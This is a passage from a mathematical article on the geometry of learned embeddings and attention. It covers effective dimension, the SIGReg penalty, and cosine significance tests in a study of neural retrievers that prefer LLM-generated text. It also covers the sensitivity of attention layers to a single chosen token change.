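A shared mean is easy to confuse with uneven variance when only the cosines are available. The GPT-2 cosines have mean 0.27 and standard deviation 0.054, so the mean squared cosine is 0.27² + 0.054² = 0.076. Its inverse would suggest an effective dimension of 13, but nearly all of the 0.076 comes from the mean.

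To separate the two, we can write the unit vectors as x = m + z, where m is the mean and z has covariance Σ. The variance of x·y for independent x and y is tr(Σ²) + 2mᵀΣm, so tr(Σ²) is at most 0.054². Since tr Σ is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73, the effective dimension of the centred embeddings is at least 0.73²/0.054² ≈ 183. It could lie anywhere between 183 and 768, because the mean of 0.27 and standard deviation of 0.054 don't determine how much of the variance comes from 2mᵀΣm.

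In November 2026, Das and Chaudhari directly measured the effective dimension of embeddings from LeJEPA, the training method with the SIGReg penalty, in which an image model learns to predict the embedding of one view of an image from that of another. For 64-dimensional embeddings of 10,000 validation images, the effective dimension was 22.6 after 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and 40.0 after 200. Sampling error can't explain the gap from 64, because a sample of ℓ Gaussian vectors has an effective dimension of about d/(1 + d/ℓ), which is 63.6 for d = 64 and ℓ = 10,000. The measured effective dimensions imply that the typical cosine between centred embeddings was about 0.21 at epoch 40 and 0.16 at epoch 200, compared with 0.125 for an even spread.

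Concentration helps explain why SIGReg misses embeddings that occupy only some of the dimensions. The penalty uses the embeddings' projections onto random directions a, whose variance is the quadratic form aᵀΣa. If the embeddings occupy 48 of the 64 dimensions evenly, this variance is 1 ± 0.10 across random directions. A batch of 256 embeddings gives a variance estimate accurate only to about ±0.09, so almost no single direction looks unusual. Das and Chaudhari show that using more directions doesn't raise the expected value of the penalty, while a larger batch does.

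Pairwise cosines are more sensitive than SIGReg to repeated images. One repeated image in a batch of 256 raises the expected value of SIGReg by 0.8%, but it multiplies the penalty based on the beta law by 6.2.

Unlike the lengths of Gaussian vectors, the lengths of the embeddings depended on their directions. Images whose views produced different embeddings tended to have short ones, because shortening them reduces the prediction error. Das and Chaudhari tried several penalties on ImageNet-100, a set of images in 100 classes. SIGReg gave an accuracy of 78.92%. Matching the Gaussian distribution of lengths and the beta law for cosines, with an extra penalty for dependence between length and direction, gave 79.98%. Dropping the extra penalty gave 81.00%. Matching the even spread more closely therefore helped, but also requiring length to be independent of direction, as in the full Gaussian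 model, was too strict.

### The beta law as a statistical baseline

Researchers also use the beta law to judge whether a cosine between learned vectors is larger than chance would produce. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied search models that rank passages by the inner product of a query embedding and a passage embedding, in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. Many of these models rank a passage rewritten by a language model above the human original. For each such pair, Huang and colleagues subtracted the embedding of the original from that of the rewrite and checked whether the differences point in a common direction.

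The threshold was 0.108, which is three standard deviations of the cosine between random vectors in 768 dimensions. About 99.7% of random pairs lie within ±0.108. In most of the 12 text collections, the average cosine between differences exceeded the threshold. In most collections, the cosine between the average difference and the direction that separates relevant from irrelevant passages in training data also exceeded it. A few collections were near or below the threshold.

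A single cosine above 0.108 is good evidence against two vectors being independent and uniformly distributed in direction. But uneven variance can also produce a cosine that large between unrelated vectors. If the differences had an effective dimension of 40, the standard deviation of a cosine would be 0.16, and about half of all unrelated pairs would have cosines outside ±0.108.

The threshold is also wrong for an average of many cosines, but here it is too high. The cosines of different pairs of random vectors are uncorrelated, so the average over all pairs among 1,000 random vectors has a standard deviation of only 0.00005. An average of 0.01 would be far larger than chance would produce under the uniform model, so a collection whose average cosine is below the 0.108 threshold may still have a common direction.

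An effect can be weak even when the cosine is significant. In the fact-checking collection FEVER, the differences had an average cosine of 0.15 with their common direction, and for one passage the cosine was −0.22. A difference with a cosine of 0.15 has only about 2% of its squared length along the common direction.

Because embeddings aren't evenly spread, Huang and colleagues added a test that doesn't assume they are. They randomly flipped the sign of each difference, which keeps the lengths and geometry of the embeddings but removes any consistent direction from human to machine text. The observed alignments were far larger than those from 1,000 such randomisations.

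This test still doesn't identify what the direction represents. An intervention gives better evidence that the direction affects ranking. Huang and colleagues removed the component along the direction from every passage embedding and measured the preference for machine text in 25 combinations of search model and data set. On average, 51% of the preference remained.

### Most inputs and all inputs

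A concentration result covers most inputs, but rare ones can behave differently. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, calculate how much a single token can change the output of a layer with random weights if we choose the token after seeing the weights.

Bombari and Mondelli study an attention layer that takes n tokens of length √d and computes the scores x_aᵀWx_b/√d. The entries of W are independent normal variables of variance 1/d, so every score has variance 1. The layer has no value matrix, so it returns weighted averages of the tokens. They define the word sensitivity as the largest relative change in the whole output that can result from adding a vector Δ of length at most √d to one token.

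For comparison, they consider a random fully connected layer, which takes all the tokens as one vector of norm √(nd). Changing one token moves this vector by at most √d, or a fraction 1/√n of its norm, and the output changes by a fraction of the same order, so a single token matters less as the text gets longer. For attention, they prove that the word sensitivity stays above a positive constant as n grows, provided n grows no faster than d/log⁴ d. This holds with high probability over W and for a change at any position.

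Orthogonal tokens make the construction easy to follow. The vector δ = (x_1 + … + x_n)/√n has length √d and an inner product of d/√n with every token. Now choose Δ = Wᵀδ, which also has length about √d. In row j, the score of the changed token rises by

x_jᵀWWᵀδ/√d ≈ (x_j·δ)/√d = √(d/n)

because WWᵀ equals the identity on average. Its random fluctuations change the result by about 1. The condition on n makes √(d/n) at least of order log² d, while all the other scores stay below log d. Softmax therefore gives the changed token nearly all the weight in these rows, and their outputs become nearly equal to it. For general tokens, Bombari and Mondelli prove that some δ has a similar effect on a constant fraction of the rows. They also construct two such changes that are far apart, so at least one of them must move the output away from its old value.

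At d = 768 and n = 20, the score rises by about 6.2, which gives the changed token about 94% of the attention weight in a typical row. At n = 1,000, the score rises by only 0.9, which has little effect. The theorem guarantees nothing at this size, because log⁴ d is about 1,950 and the constants are unspecified. In simulations with BERT's embeddings of film reviews, Bombari and Mondelli searched for the worst Δ by gradient ascent. The relative change stayed above 1 even for long texts. When they replaced softmax with a ReLU, the relative change was smaller and seemed to fall with n.

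Real embeddings are easier to redirect than orthogonal tokens because they share a mean. If their average cosine is ρ, we can point δ along the mean, and its inner product with a typical token is about √ρ·d. The score then rises by √(ρd), which doesn't depend on n. For ρ = 0.27 and d = 768, the rise is 14, enough to take half of the attention weight in a typical row of a million keys. Softmax ignores a mean shared by all the keys, but a single key aligned with that mean can raise its score for all the queries at once.

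This is consistent with concentration because the earlier results fix the tokens and then draw the weights, whereas here Δ depends on W. A Δ drawn independently of W changes each score by a random amount with standard deviation at most 1, and the relative change in the output is of order 1/√n. To have half the constructed effect, Δ would need a cosine of about 0.5 with Wᵀδ. In 768 dimensions, the probability of this is at most exp(−96), or 2 × 10⁻⁴², so a vocabulary of 50,000 random vectors would almost certainly contain no such token. The theorem allows any vector of limited length, so it applies to points in embedding space, and Bombari and Mondelli leave actual vocabularies to future work.

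Bombari and Mondelli also connect sensitivity with learning. Suppose a linear classifier on top of a random layer gives nearly the same prediction for two texts that differ in one token but have opposite labels, 1 and −1. After fine-tuning on one text, a classifier on fully connected features must have a squared error close to 4 on the other. With attention features, they found token changes that brought the error close to 0 in texts of 40 and 120 tokens, but they have no proof for this case.

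*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) measures sensitivity within a single row as the total weight that moves when every score changes by at most a small ε. If the scores rise by ε for keys that hold a share m of the weight and fall by ε for the rest, the total movement is 4m(1−m)ε. This is largest when m = 1/2, so nearly uniform rows are close to the maximum and frozen rows have no sensitivity. This is consistent with the small effect of typical tokens, because changing a token alters only one score in each of the other rows, and in a nearly uniform row a small change ε in one score shifts that key's weight by about ε/n.

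Later experiments looked at trained models. In one, reported in the 2026 paper *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, a classifier with one layer and one head learned a task in which every token reveals the label, so averaging the tokens evenly would have worked. Softmax was still expected to concentrate on a few tokens, and changing one token easily reversed the prediction. The effect faded with more heads and layers because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

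A larger scale factor also increases sensitivity. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025), multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with log n made small changes to the input alter a model's next token much more often. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) tested a trained 12-layer BERT model on 500 examples, replacing the tokens whose replacement disturbed the sentence least. Even with these mild changes, the average difference in the hidden states increased from layer to layer, except in the last.

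### Trained query and key matrices

With random weights, the exceptional direction depends on the whole matrix W and on the tokens, but with trained weights it can come from the score matrix M = W_QᵀW_K alone. In the first layer of a trained BERT model, Bombari and Mondelli took the key direction with the largest singular value in each head and averaged these directions over the heads. Adding the rescaled average to one token of a text of about 200 tokens greatly changed the embeddings after the first layer, and the change grew in deeper layers. In a shorter text, altering a token this way shifted a head's attention to that token.

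The effect depends on the stable rank R of M, which is ‖M‖_F²/‖M‖_op². When queries are evenly spread, the scores in a typical row have a spread proportional to ‖M‖_F. A key of length √d along the strongest direction has a score proportional to ‖M‖_op√d times the query's component along the matching query direction. When that component is 1, the key's score is √(d/R) times the typical spread. The table applies this to three possible heads with d = 768 and d_k = 64.

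| Singular values of M | Stable rank | Kurtosis over random pairs | Variation of τ² between rows | Score of a key along the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 equal | 64 | 3.09 | 18% | 3.5 τ |
| Four hold half of ‖M‖_F² | 8 | 3.40 | 37% | 9.8 τ |
| One holds half of ‖M‖_F² | 2 | 4.52 | 71% | 19.6 τ |

Strong directions that keep a fixed share of ‖M‖_F² as d grows violate the norm condition for Gaussian scores. They are hard to detect from a histogram of scores. One head in the table has a kurtosis of 3.4, which is easy to mistake for that of a normal distribution, yet a key along its top direction scores almost ten standard deviations above an average key. Uneven embeddings can strengthen the effect, because for tokens with covariance Σ the relevant matrix is Σ^(1/2)MΣ^(1/2), in which the strong directions of the tokens and the weights can reinforce each other. If the queries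 also share a mean along the strong direction, most rows favour the same key.

Strong directions also raise the variance of the scores. *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers* (2025) identifies softmax's sensitivity to this variance as a main cause of attention collapsing onto single tokens during training. Methods that control the variance or are insensitive to it prevented the collapse in language models and in a small attention-only model.

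The Gaussian model can be far off for the largest scores in a trained model's rows. When a row lengthens from 8,192 to 32,768 keys, the critical scale Λ of Hayase and Karakida grows by 7% for independent Gaussian scores, but by 28% with the exponent they measured in Qwen-7B-Chat. Over the same range, log n grows by only 15%. Since Λ is log N(Δ)/Δ and N(Δ) can't exceed n, the gap Δ must shrink as the row gets longer if Λ grows faster than log n. The top keys in Qwen's rows therefore become harder to separate much faster than they would with independent Gaussian scores. The smaller GPT model, which has shorter contexts, stayed closer to the Gaussian law.
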